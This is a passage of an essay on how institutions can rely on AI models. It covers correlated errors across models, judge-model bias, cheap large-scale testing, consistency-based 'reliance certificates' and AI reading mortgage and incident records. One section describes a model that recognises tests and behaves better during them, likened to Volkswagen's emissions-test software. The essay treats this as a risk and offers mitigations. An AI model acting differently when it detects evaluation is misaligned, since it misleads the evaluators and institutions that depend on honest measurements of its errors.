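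This makes it less reliable to have one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview when each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random.

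*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much we would expect independent models to agree. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting, so even models with nothing in common would often make the same mistakes. The 33 percent baseline doesn't account for this, so it probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. But a bank that wants a second opinion has the same problem whatever causes the agreement.

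Raghavan, who helped start the debate, co-wrote the other reply. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If there are two jobs and three applicants, one applicant will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If nobody knows how the algorithms rank people, each applicant has a one in three chance of being left out either way. Discrimination may even be easier to detect when one algorithm causes it. They do accept that a varied set of algorithms provides more information than a single algorithm of similar quality.

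Their argument about exclusion works for jobs because the number of jobs is fixed, but it doesn't carry over to fraud detection. If every bank's model wrongly flags the same customer, that customer may be left without a bank account, and nobody else gains one.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a lithium tablet in a trial, an AI model might behave better during a test if something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested. In a well-known precedent, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while a test was running. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

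Suppose a model makes a serious error in one real case in 1,000, recognises 90 percent of tests as tests, and makes no errors in those. Testers will measure an error rate of one in 10,000, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong figure. Barkett and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators can't verify that whatever makes a model safe in a test will also make it safe in use. Institutions can reduce the problem by testing on copies of real work and by checking a random sample of what the model does in ordinary use. This is more expensive, and it isn't a safe way to find errors that are too harmful to allow even once.

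### Cheap tests and cheap explanations

In other ways AI is easier to rely on sensibly than most of the artifacts in the table. Nobody can fly a new airliner for three billion hours, but if running a model on a test case costs one cent, three million cases cost $30,000. A model that gets them all right probably has an error rate below one in a million on cases like those. An institution can also keep its test cases and run them again on every new version, which makes up for much of what it loses when a model changes. For this reason, the prediction about versions is the most likely of the five to fail.

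The hardest part of checking a model's recommendations is knowing the right answers, so some researchers are trying to do without them. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for a single recommendation. An automated program asks the model the same question several times, then rewords it or changes the order of the options, then makes the situation more specific, and finally moves to broader or related situations. A recommendation gets no support if it changes when the question is merely reworded, and the strongest grade if it stays the same through every stage.

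Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models. For every model, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation got a higher grade, and for six models the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. The method is an easy way to find recommendations that nobody should rely on. A high grade is less informative than a low one, because a model can be consistently wrong, and so can the people who agree with it. If a regulator ever wrote such certificates into a rule, they would be a good place to test the first prediction.

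AI can also help institutions understand their other opaque artifacts, as it already does with old code. Buyers of AAA securities didn't look inside them partly because of the cost. If an AI system could read a mortgage file for five cents, the buyer of the CDO in Hardie and MacKenzie's example could have examined all 352,000 mortgages for less than $18,000. The buyer would then rely on the AI system's reading, but could check a few hundred files by hand to see how accurate it was.

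In the Horizon case, an AI system could have compared every sub-postmaster's complaint with Fujitsu's 218,000 incident records in a few days. But the Post Office already had the right to ask for better evidence and seldom used it. A sub-postmaster with the same AI system but without the records could have done no more than Misra's expert did.
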